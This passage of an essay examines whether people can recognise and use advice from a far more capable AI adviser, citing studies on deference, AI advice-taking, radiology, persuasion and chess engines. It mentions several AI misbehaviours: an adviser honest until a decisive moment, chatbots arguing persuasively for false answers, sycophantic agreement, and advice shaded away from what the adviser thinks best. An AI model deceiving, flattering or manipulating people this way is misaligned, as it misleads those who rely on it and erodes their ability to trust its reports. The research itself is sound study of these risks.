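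It also takes many cases to show that an adviser is reliable. An adviser that was right 99% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting 299 answers in a row right (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). A listener who wants to be reasonably sure that the error rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 scored answers without a mistake, and about 3,000 to be equally sure that it is below 0.1%. The scored questions have to resemble the one at issue, since 300 correct weather forecasts are weak evidence about advice on a constitution. Even a perfect record wouldn't rule out deception, because an adviser that planned to deceive its listeners once, when it mattered most, would try to answer correctly until then.

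Levy doubts that any of Goldman's five criteria can help a novice who does not know whom to trust. He thinks people use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already accept to new ones, so someone who starts with bad sources will end up with more of them. This seems right about climate change and vaccines, but his examples are all disputes that have persisted. He says himself that if track records could have settled these disputes, people would already have used them. His sample therefore leaves out the cases in which the criteria worked. A new adviser that makes many checkable predictions could still earn trust from people who began with little.

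### Why people misjudge those who are better than they are

Listeners may misread even good evidence. The psychologist David Dunning calls this the problem of the "flawed evaluator". Dunning (2015) argues in *On Identifying Human Capital* that most people who judge expertise have flawed expertise of their own, so they overlook incompetence in themselves and genius in others. Organisations then have trouble recognising their most expert members, and polling a crowd can mislead when too few people can identify the best idea.

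This work grew out of the Dunning–Kruger effect. In experiments that Dunning and Justin Kruger published in 1999, people who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic were on average at about the 12th percentile but put themselves at about the 62nd. The usual explanation is that people need the same skills to notice they are doing badly as they need to do well.

Critics object that ordinary statistical effects can produce most of this pattern. Suppose people have no idea how good they are, and their guesses scatter around the 65th percentile regardless of skill. The bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, will overestimate themselves by about 52 points on average, and the top quarter will underestimate themselves by about 22. The graph will look like the published one, even though the weak performers have no less insight than the strong ones.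 Real people have some idea of their skill, but noisy tests and a general tendency to rate oneself above average push the results in the same direction.

The objection is mostly about how people rate themselves, but a listener has to rate somebody else. Kruger and Dunning also asked participants to grade other people's grammar tests. The low scorers graded less accurately, and seeing better work did not lower their opinion of their own. Random error may explain some of this too, but a listener whose ratings are mostly noise will still tend to rate the best performer too low.

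People also give too little weight to differences in skill that they can plainly see. Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015) describes an experiment by Mahmoodi and colleagues in which 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China worked in pairs, each pair doing 256 rounds of a visual task. In each round, each man said privately which of two brief displays had contained a faint target, and how confident he was. When the two men disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, made the joint decision.

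When the partners disagreed, the more skilled one was right about 70% of the time. He still went with the weaker partner's answer in more than 40% of disagreements, while the weaker partner deferred to him only about half the time. If he had given way at random in 40% of disagreements, his decisions would have been right 54% of the time, compared with 70% if he had never given way. The real loss was probably smaller, because confidence gave the men some idea of when to switch. The bias persisted when the experimenters showed the men their scores, paid them for correct decisions, or secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner.

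The researchers suggest that people want to share the blame for mistakes and to avoid excluding anyone. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which further hides differences in ability. It is unclear how much of this would apply to a machine. People may not mind excluding one, but a minister could still want to share responsibility with an AI, or to feel that their own view counts. Experiments on how people weigh AI advice give a more direct answer.

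### When one correct member can carry a group

Governments and companies usually decide in groups, and a group needs only one capable member if the others can recognise a correct answer when they see it. Psychologists call this "truth wins". In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis proposed that it depends on demonstrability, which requires four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a conceptual system for solving the problem, such as algebra.
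2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who can't solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. Members who can solve it have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

Mathematics is the standard example of high demonstrability. If one member of a group works out that a circle of radius 5 has an area of about 78.5, anyone who knows the formula can confirm it. A jury choosing the best painting in an art show can't confirm its choice this way, because its members may not agree on whether originality matters more than technique. *The more the merrier?* notes that when demonstrability is low, the majority may not adopt the right answer even if somebody has found it.

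A group's success can depend heavily on whether one member who finds the right answer can convince the rest. In a group of five whose members each have an independent 20% chance of solving a problem, at least one will solve it 67% of the time. The group will succeed just as often if it adopts the correct answer whenever a member finds it. If the answer needs a majority and only those who found it vote for it, the group will succeed about 6% of the time. *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (Laughlin, 2011) finds that cooperative groups outperform individuals on a wide range of problems, but it concentrates on tasks with demonstrably correct answers.

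Studies of group problem-solving indicate that the strength of the correct member's argument predicts whether the majority comes to agree (*The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion*). The member's confidence does not seem to be what persuades them. This is encouraging for a committee with a superintelligent adviser, at least on problems like algebra, because the adviser would be well able to demonstrate its answer, as the fourth condition requires. Its motivation, however, would be open to question.

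The third condition would be the hardest to meet, because it depends on what the listeners know. They could confirm some answers they could never have found, most clearly formal proofs. Other problems are only partly demonstrable. For example, evidence can rule out a false explanation of an epidemic, but several explanations may fit everything known so far, and choosing among them requires judgement. Many political questions also fail the first condition, because the parties do not agree on what would count as a solution.

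The listeners also have to want the right answer, which is not one of the four conditions. The business researcher Nate Meikle remarks in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) that people in a meeting may care more about pleasing the boss than about finding the right answer. The Thiokol managers who overruled their engineers before the Challenger launch were in a somewhat similar position with NASA.

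### Should an authority's belief replace one's own reasons?

A listener may have good evidence that an adviser is the better judge but be unable to check its latest recommendation. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that the listener's own opinion should then not count at all. In her view, called preemptionism, an authority's belief replaces the listener's own reasons for or against a conclusion rather than being added to them.

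*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for preemptionism, which is based on track records. If the adviser is more reliable than the listener, any compromise between their opinions risks making the result less accurate. For instance, suppose the adviser answers 99% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the listener 70%, with independent errors. They disagree on about 30% of the questions, and the adviser is right in about 98% of those disagreements. A listener who always defers is right 99% of the time, but one who overrules the adviser in a random tenth of their disagreements is right about 96% of the time.

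This is a strong argument against overruling the adviser on a hunch, but it doesn't show that the listener's opinion is worthless as evidence. The adviser is right with probability 99.6% when the two agree and 97.7% when they disagree. A listener who combined the opinions correctly would always choose the adviser's answer, but would be slightly less sure of it when they disagreed. So in ordinary cases, preemptionism and a careful weighing of all the evidence lead to the same answers.

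Jennifer Lackey objects that preemptionism can trap people in corrupt communities, because those who have learned to trust the wrong authority have set aside the reasons that might have led them to doubt it. Lange thinks AI makes this worse. A human expert may hesitate or contradict themselves, but AI systems often don't show these signs of failure, and their general success can lead users to assume that the system has already considered every objection.

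Lange proposes a total-evidence account, in which users treat an AI's output as a strong reason to believe something and weigh it with their other reasons. Users defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable, if there are signs of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have relevant evidence that the system plausibly did not take into account. Lange believes few current systems meet the standard for default deference. He also expects his account to preserve human skill, since experts who must watch for these conditions keep exercising their own judgement.

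Some of these safeguards would weaken as the adviser improved. No human would be as reliable as a superintelligence on the questions where it excels, and a listener would rarely know of evidence the superintelligence had missed. Deferring to it only on subjects where it has proved reliable would remain useful for longer, because that depends on its track record and not on the listener's ability to follow its reasoning.

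### A trusted adviser recommends something monstrous

Suppose an adviser on natural disasters has made recommendations that were right 99% of the time. It now tells a government to destroy a dam above an inhabited valley immediately, without warning the residents. It says this will save far more people elsewhere, but nobody can follow its explanation. What should the government do?

On a strict preemptionist view, officials should be 99% confident that the recommendation is right. The adviser's judgement replaces their own reasons, including their horror at drowning thousands of people. Preemptionists can reply that officials are allowed to stop treating the adviser as an authority, and some preemptionists, such as Constantin and Grundmann, allow for evidence against a source's credibility. But if the recommendation itself counts as such evidence, the officials are again relying on their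 own moral and factual beliefs. If it doesn't, they have no protection against a wrong recommendation until other evidence turns up, which could be after the valley has flooded.

Lackey's objection supports treating horror at a recommendation as evidence against it, and a calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the adviser makes 100,000 recommendations, and one in 10,000 of the right ones looks monstrous, compared with one in 20 of the wrong ones.

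| | Looks ordinary | Looks monstrous |
|---|---|---|
| Right (99,000) | 98,990 | 10 |
| Wrong (1,000) | 950 | 50 |

The adviser is right 99% of the time overall, but only 10 of its 60 monstrous-looking recommendations (17%) are right. This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Monstrous-looking advice is more likely wrong than right only if it is more than 99 times as common among the wrong recommendations as among the right ones. If it were only ten times as common, 91% of the monstrous-looking recommendations would be right.

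Nobody would know the true ratio for a new adviser. On the assumptions in the table, only about one recommendation in 1,700 looks monstrous, so a record of 300 cases would probably not contain any. On Lange's account, the government should therefore not defer here, because the domain in which the adviser has proven itself does not include advice of this kind. The record is also about facts, so it may show that the adviser is good at predicting floods, but not that it can judge whom a government may kill.

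Refusing to defer can also do harm, because advice that looks monstrous is sometimes right. During the Boston smallpox epidemic of 1721, the physician Zabdiel Boylston deliberately infected healthy people with the disease, which infuriated much of the town. About 2% of his patients died, compared with about 14% of those who caught smallpox naturally. A more capable adviser would probably find more such cases, and people who always rejected advice that horrified them would miss them. Unlike the officials below the dam, Bostonians could count the deaths and change their minds.

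Even officials who accepted the full 99% would not have to act on it. Preemptionism is a view about what to believe, and whether to act also depends on the stakes, as it did for the adviser that was right nine times in ten. If there is any time before the decision, the government should use it to check the adviser's factual claims, starting with whether the larger flood is coming.

This case is easier than one in which the harm is hidden, because the recommendation looks as bad as it may turn out to be. If an adviser like Vinge's prisoner made a harmful plan look ordinary, people would feel no horror to warn them against it.

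## How do people respond to advice from AI now?

In most psychological experiments on advice, a participant estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise the first one. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, hears an adviser say 600 km and settles on 460 km. They have moved 60 km of the 200 km towards the adviser's estimate, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

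*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Experimenters typically described the adviser as a novice, another participant or an expert. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser sounded poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser sounded good. The participants' age, gender and culture made no detectable difference. One explanation for these low percentages is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's.

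Moving only a third of the way costs little when the adviser is a peer. Suppose both parties' errors are independent and average out to zero, with a typical (root-mean-square) size of s for the listener and a for the adviser. At weight w, the typical size of the final error is

√((1 − w)²s² + w²a²).

If the adviser and the listener are equally accurate, the best weight for the listener to put on the advice is 0.5, which means moving halfway towards it. This reduces the listener's error by 29%, and a weight of 0.37 still reduces it by 27%. But if the adviser's errors are a tenth the size of the listener's, the best weight is 0.99. A listener who moves only 48% of the way towards the advice, as people did for advisers who sounded good, keeps about 52% of the original error and ends up five times as far from the truth as the adviser. If people discounted a superintelligence's advice as they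 discount that of human experts, they would waste most of what it could offer on questions of this kind.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may start out trusting an algorithm's advice and lose that trust once they see it fail, which would explain why two early findings seem to conflict. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it had done better than a human forecaster. They called this "algorithm aversion". In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which they called "algorithm appreciation". Dietvorst's group also found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its output, even slightly.

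Recent studies don't settle whether people prefer human advice to AI advice. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and varied what they knew about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers. However, the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions.

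Whether people like or dislike machines only partly determines how well they use AI advice. Someone who trusts AI slightly too little on every question could still do well by following it more when it is right than when it is wrong. Studies that control whether the advice is right test more directly whether people do this.

### Radiologists with a more accurate AI

The best evidence of missed advice among professionals comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists diagnosed past patients from chest X-rays. Sometimes they saw only the image, and other times they also saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced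 specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI's confidence was very high or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI's confidence was low or the radiologist was confident. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses.

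Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and they treated the two as independent although both came partly from the same X-ray. As an example of the second error, suppose a disease is initially as likely as not, and a shadow on the image raises its probability to 75%. The AI, judging from the same shadow, also reports 75%. The correct estimate is still 75%, but a radiologist who counts the AI's report as separate evidence multiplies odds of 3 to 1 by 3 again to get 9 to 1, or 90%. In the researchers' model, radiologists who only underweighted the AI would still do better with it than without it, so double counting is needed to explain why its predictions sometimes did harm.

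Lange's total-evidence account, on which users weigh an AI's output together with their other reasons, looks harder to apply after this experiment. The radiologists weighed the AI's output against their own reading, but on average gained nothing from doing so. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless people can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, argued similarly for separate roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol. He described radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence", according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

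The AI in this experiment was an image classifier that output probabilities with no explanation. A chatbot that explained its diagnosis might have influenced the radiologists more, but that would have helped only when the diagnosis was right.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

People without expertise often make the opposite error. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They could decline any question. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

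In some conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers on request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2: participants also rated their confidence | No | 17% | 1% |
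| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes before each question | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer appeared unasked | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the second experiment, with no money at stake, access to the AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. With money at stake, participants asked for the AI's advice slightly less often (4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4) and 17% of their answers were correct, but they still almost never declined to answer. They would have lost nothing by declining every question, but if the percentages refer to all the questions, they lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with about 1 cent for those without the AI.

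Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", because the advice was so bad. This seems too strong, because the participants didn't know how bad it was. Chatbots are right about many things, and leading models often answered most of these film questions correctly when the researchers tried them. Generally following such advice may be a good policy, even if it fails on questions chosen to make it fail. But the experiments do show that many people lack a good way to notice such questions, and that a small financial penalty for errors doesn't give them one.

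### Can people learn that an adviser is always wrong?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students repeated chances to find out how reliable an AI adviser was. The students first answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of them with the AI, which the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer. The AI was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The instructions warned students that the AI might not always be correct.

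In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student was unsure about. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI argued for a false answer. The table shows how often students adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question.

| Student's first answer | Told the correct answer after each conversation? | AI right four times before | AI wrong four times before |
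|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who were told the correct answers adjusted their trust, but not by enough. Among unsure students, 61% still accepted the answer of an adviser they had seen fail four times out of four, though the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. When students weren't told the correct answers, the adviser's record made no significant difference. Trust mostly started high and fell when students saw errors, which fits older findings on algorithm aversion.

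The students' own knowledge gave them some protection against false arguments. In the first conversation, which was about a question they had answered confidently, the AI won them over 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions where students in the first experiment were least sure, it succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students could tell good advice from bad only on subjects where they already had some idea of the answer, which is where people need advice least.

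The third row of the table also includes a small-scale version of the adviser that is honest until it matters. Students confirmed that four of the AI's answers were correct, and then it persuaded two-thirds of them to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The AI's good record thus made people easier to mislead. In the first experiment, students who had watched the AI repeatedly fail noticed that it was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations.

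These conversations were short, and the participants were undergraduates who had little to lose by being wrong. The AI was also instructed to mislead them, unlike most commercial assistants. How much of its success came from skill at persuasion is a separate question from how well people track its reliability. On the second question, the comparison between students who had feedback and students who didn't is fairly convincing, because the third experiment randomly assigned students to the two groups and reproduced the earlier result.

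### Stated preferences and actual choices

People's opinions of AI advisers are a poor guide to how much they follow AI advice. Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* reports that only about 18% of American adults have used AI tools for financial guidance. People show less reluctance in experiments where they invest for real payoffs. Musso and Kappes (2023) asked 138 people in one experiment and 578 in another which kind of adviser they preferred. The participants then played an investment game for 32 or 26 rounds with advice from either an AI or a person. Musso's *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* reports that they took AI and human advice into account to a similar degree despite their preferences.

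*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) describes three other paid experiments, with 1,176 participants. People followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a financial professional, and were more satisfied with them. But when participants could choose their adviser before seeing any recommendations, most chose the professional, probably because they were still unsure what the AI could do. If so, someone who never consults an AI could miss advice they would have followed.

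People can also rate an AI adviser highly without changing their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with no one. Participants rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, by nearly one standard deviation on each measure. Average donations were £25.80 with the AI, £28.30 with a human adviser and £30.40 with no adviser, and the differences were not statistically significant.

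Human advice made no detectable difference either, so the result doesn't show that people resisted the AI in particular. The AI also affirmed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the two kinds of adviser suggested an amount, their averages were almost the same (£36.70 and £35.90). Yet when the researchers asked the AI to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, so in conversation it seems to have adapted to the person it was advising. The weight of advice is undefined when the advice equals the listener's first estimate, because the denominator is zero, and an adviser that mostly agrees with people comes close to that case. People may like an adviser that agrees with them, since those who thought their adviser sycophantic also tended to find it less manipulative.

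People also want more than agreement from an adviser. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers' replies to everyday moral dilemmas, tailored to each participant's values as measured by a questionnaire. When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they most often picked the adviser that reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour (40% of choices). They were more willing to consult an adviser than to let one act for them. For new tasks, they rejected all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult and in 38% of choices about whom to let act on their behalf. These choices were hypothetical, so the percentages may not carry over to real delegation.

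When their own money is at risk, people may be more willing to follow an AI's advice if a human adviser is involved. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, a field experiment with 137 bank customers summarised by HEC Paris, found that customers were much more likely to follow investment advice from a human adviser and an AI together than from the AI alone. The difference was 15.5 percentage points in riskier decisions, and customers who received the joint advice also earned better returns. The banker's involvement might reassure customers because bankers catch errors, or simply because customers are used to trusting bankers, which wouldn't protect them if the AI's advice were bad.

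### When each error is more likely

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested the effects of good and bad AI advice on the same task. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better regardless of what they did. According to the University of Bayreuth (2026), the better fund was always the cheaper one, and participants earned more if they chose it. An AI chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose it by over 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when participants believed that a bank with a disclosed interest had provided it. Human advisers, whom the researchers paid to persuade, had a significantly smaller effect.

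If we take the two effects as 20 and 30 points, a chatbot has to promote the better fund more than 60% of the time to do more good than harm. Most people would expect a decent adviser to do that. But many participants chose the worse fund when the chatbot promoted it, even though they could have compared the funds' costs themselves.

Good advice also seems to change what people do outside experiments. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) matched the questions that American investors asked an AI assistant with their trading records. After they began using the assistant, they shifted their investments by 7.6 percentage points from individual stocks towards index funds. This reduced the expected return they lost to poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for the least diversified investors. The investors chose when to start using the assistant,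 so some may have already been planning to diversify, but the larger gain among the least diversified suggests that the advice reached people who needed it.

Present evidence suggests that people are more likely to trust bad advice than to miss good advice when they know little about the question, the AI answers fluently and nobody reveals the truth soon afterwards. The film and reasoning experiments both met these conditions. People are more likely to miss good advice when they have professional judgement of their own and the AI offers only a number, as in radiology, or when they can avoid consulting it at all. When Jones and colleagues had the AI argue for a false answer in conversation, it persuaded 42% of the students who had been confident of the right one, compared with 17% when they saw only a one-line statement of its answer. Making advice more conversational would therefore be a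 risky way to get people to accept good advice, unless the adviser was reliable.

A wider capability gap would put more people in the position of the unsure students, because even experts would have little knowledge of their own to check the AI's advice against. This suggests that misplaced trust would become more common. But governments and companies also have firm opinions, internal rivals and reasons to avoid blame, which make advice easier to ignore, and these experiments didn't reproduce those conditions.

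None of these studies involved a superhuman adviser on a strategic question. In the radiology experiment, about a fifth of the radiologists were more accurate than the AI. The film and reasoning questions had short answers that the researchers already knew, and the investment choices were simple. A cabinet that asked a superintelligence how to end a war would have strong views of its own, as the radiologists did, and might not learn for years whether the advice was good, so it could easily make either error.

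## Can a weaker party carry out a stronger adviser's plan?

Suppose a city asks an adviser how to repair its water system, and the adviser knows of two plans. The ambitious plan has five steps and is worth 100 if every step succeeds and nothing otherwise. The simple plan is worth 45 on average. An adviser that got each step right 99% of the time would choose the ambitious plan for itself and earn about 95 on average (0.99⁵ × 100). The city gets each step right only 80% of the time, so it would earn about 33 on average from the ambitious plan. The ambitious plan is better for the city only if the city gets each step right more than about 85% of the time.

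The adviser's best action is therefore bad advice for the city, even though the adviser is honest and the city trusts it completely. The city would do better if it distrusted the adviser and stuck to the simple plan.

Chess players meet this problem when they study with engines, because an engine's evaluation of a position assumes that both sides will go on to find the best moves. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models the chance that a player finds the best move rather than the second best as

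1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ is how much better the best move is and Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably notice. He sets Δ₀ at the value of one pawn for beginners and a tenth of a pawn for experts. If the best move is always better by half a pawn, a beginner finds it 62% of the time and an expert 99%. Over four moves by each side, the beginner finds the whole sequence about 2% of the time and the expert about 95%.

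Barthelemy applied the model to 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship and concluded that engine evaluations often have little practical value for non-experts. His skill levels are rough assumptions, and he didn't test beginners on these positions. Missing the best move also often does little harm, whereas one failed step ruins the city's ambitious plan. But the calculation shows how an evaluation can be correct even though most players would never reach the result it predicts.

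### When following most of the advice is worse than following none

A listener may also follow some parts of a plan and not others. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who already has a baseline policy, meaning a usual way of acting in each situation, and who receives recommendations from an algorithm. At each step the person follows the recommendation with probability θ, called their adherence, and otherwise acts as before:

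effective policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × baseline policy.

It seems natural that the result would lie somewhere between those of the two policies, but it can be worse than both. Their example is abstract, but it could describe a doctor whose usual treatment leads to a lasting recovery. A new treatment leads to the same recovery with a small extra benefit, as long as the doctor follows it up correctly. The doctor has no experience with it, and the follow-up that comes naturally to them would cause lasting harm. The formula gives these results when each period counts half as much as the one before:

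| How often the doctor follows the advice | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.50 |
| 50% of the time | 0.275 |
| 90% of the time | 0.455 |
| 95% of the time | 0.50 |
| Always | 0.55 |

A doctor with 90% adherence starts the new treatment in 90% of cases and gains 0.05 in each, an average of 0.045 across all cases. In a tenth of those cases, or 9% of the total, the doctor falls back on habit at the follow-up. Each of these mistakes loses 1, so the average loss is 0.09, twice the gain. The adviser should recommend the usual treatment unless the doctor follows the advice more than 95% of the time.

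Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence between 0 and 100%, there are problems in which recommending the optimal policy leaves the listener worse off than no advice, and that this loss has no upper limit. This is a worst case, built by making the harm last longer and longer. They also show that if each decision stands alone, as with a series of unrelated patients who each need one treatment, the best action is also the best advice at any adherence. The danger comes from plans in which one step puts the listener in a situation that they habitually handle badly.

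Their remedy is adherence-aware advice, the policy that gives the best result after allowing for how the listener is expected to deviate from it. If the adviser models the listener correctly, such advice never does worse than no advice, because the adviser can always recommend what the listener already does. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated the maintenance of a machine whose operator habitually never repairs it. Recommending the optimal policy gave results up to 13% worse than adherence-aware advice, but the gap disappeared once adherence reached 88%. When the operator's habits were more sensible, the gap was at most 4%.

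Adherence is often far below 88%. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode 71% of a forecasting tool's recommendations, which reduced profitability by about 6%. They also cite the World Health Organization's estimate that patients with chronic illnesses follow only about half of their long-term treatment. But some deviations are sensible. Workers in Alibaba's warehouses packed some orders into smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended, because the algorithm didn't account for items that fold. When researchers changed the recommendations for orders where workers were likely to override them, overrides fell by 19% and packing time by 4.5%.

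Advice can also change how likely people are to follow later advice. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patients who become less likely to follow daily treatment recommendations if they find them burdensome, and sometimes more likely if following them builds confidence. The treatment that would help most today may therefore be the wrong one to recommend if it makes the patient give up next week.

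*Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) models a person whose action depends on both the recommendation and the situation, such as a driver who only roughly follows a recommended acceleration. The adviser has to choose the recommendation that leads to the best action, which may differ from the best action itself. For example, if drivers always go 10 km/h faster than the recommended speed, an adviser that wants them to drive at 100 km/h should recommend 90. But a driver who finds out may start driving 20 km/h over the recommendation. The adviser could lose some of the trust it relies on, because its advice no longer plainly states what it thinks best.

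### Moves that a weaker player can follow up

Chess is a good place to test tailored advice, because researchers have strong engines, millions of human games and a clear measure of success. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, compare advice that assumes excellent play afterwards with advice that assumes ordinary human play. They use two standard quantities. V(s) is the expected result from situation s if a given policy makes all the later decisions. Q(s, a) is the expected result of taking action a in situation s and then following that policy:

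Q(s, a) = immediate reward + expected V of the next situation.

In chess, V and Q are both expected scores. The engine Stockfish picks the move with the highest Q, assuming near-perfect play will follow. A value-aware intervention is the move with the highest Q under the human's own policy. The city's two water-system plans differ in the same way. The ambitious plan has a Q of 95 under the adviser's policy and 33 under the city's.

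If the adviser can choose only one move in a game and has an accurate model of the player, the value-aware move is by definition the best choice. Narayanan and colleagues built such a model by training a neural network on 256 million positions from online games, with the players' ratings as an input. They then simulated the rest of the game after a single recommended move, using 100,000 positions at each of five ratings. The value-aware move did better than Stockfish's move at every rating, by over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 points for those rated 2,400.

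The advantage depended on how often the adviser stepped in. For players rated 800, value-aware advice did better than Stockfish's moves even when the adviser chose as many as half of the moves. At 2,400, it did better only up to about 5%, and Stockfish's moves were better beyond that, probably because an adviser that chooses most of the moves can carry out its own plan. A listener who will keep asking for help can therefore take on harder plans than one who gets a single recommendation, but also becomes more dependent on the adviser.

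Narayanan and colleagues then ran a study with 20 players and 600 games. Detecting a difference of one or two points could have taken tens of thousands of games, so they chose positions where the model predicted that the value-aware move would beat both Stockfish's move and a typical human move by at least 20 points. In each game, a player took over after one of these three moves and played on against the human-like model.

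Players rated below 2,000 did significantly better after value-aware moves than after either of the others. At the lowest ratings, the difference exceeded 35 points. The strongest players did equally well after value-aware moves and Stockfish's, although the model had predicted a difference of at least 20 points. Researchers who pick the positions with the largest predicted differences will tend to pick ones where the model exaggerates, so some shortfall is expected. This selection effect can't explain why the difference was larger than predicted for the weakest players, so the model probably misjudged both groups.

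The study is good evidence that the best move can be the wrong one to recommend to an ordinary player. It doesn't show how much tailoring advice to the player would help in a typical game, where the simulations suggest the benefit is small. The players also couldn't reject the advice, because the recommended move was already on the board. They might not have played a strange move if it had only been suggested.

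### Engines that are worse at chess but better partners

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, went further and built chess engines specifically to work with weak partners. The weak partner was a version of Maia, a neural network that imitates human players, trained on games by players rated around 1,100. The strong engine to beat was Leela, an open-source relative of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Each team paired a strong engine with a copy of Maia, and the teams played two variants of chess. In the tag-team variant, a coin toss before each move decided which partner would make it. In "hand and brain", the strong engine named a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chose the move.

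The researchers built three kinds of engine. One searched ahead on the assumption that everyone plays like Maia, another used models of the other players to look two half-moves ahead, and the third was a version of Leela retrained on games from the two variants. All three beat Leela's team in both variants, scoring up to 66% in tag team and 60% in hand and brain. In ordinary chess against Leela itself, the tag-team versions scored only between 0.5% and 14%, which correspond to deficits of roughly 920 and 320 Elo points.

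Being weaker was not enough to make an engine a good partner. In hand and brain, a team in which Maia made all the decisions scored only about 40% against Leela's team. The best tag-team engine won even though its own moves gave up, on average, 0.21 percentage points more winning probability than Leela's. Its partner's moves gave up 0.84 points less than those of Leela's partner, so its team came out ahead by an average of 0.63 points per pair of moves.

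Some of this improvement came from the engine steering the opposing Maia into mistakes. Hamade and colleagues call this "tricking" and measure it separately from "helping" the partner. Both rely on predicting what a weak player will do next.

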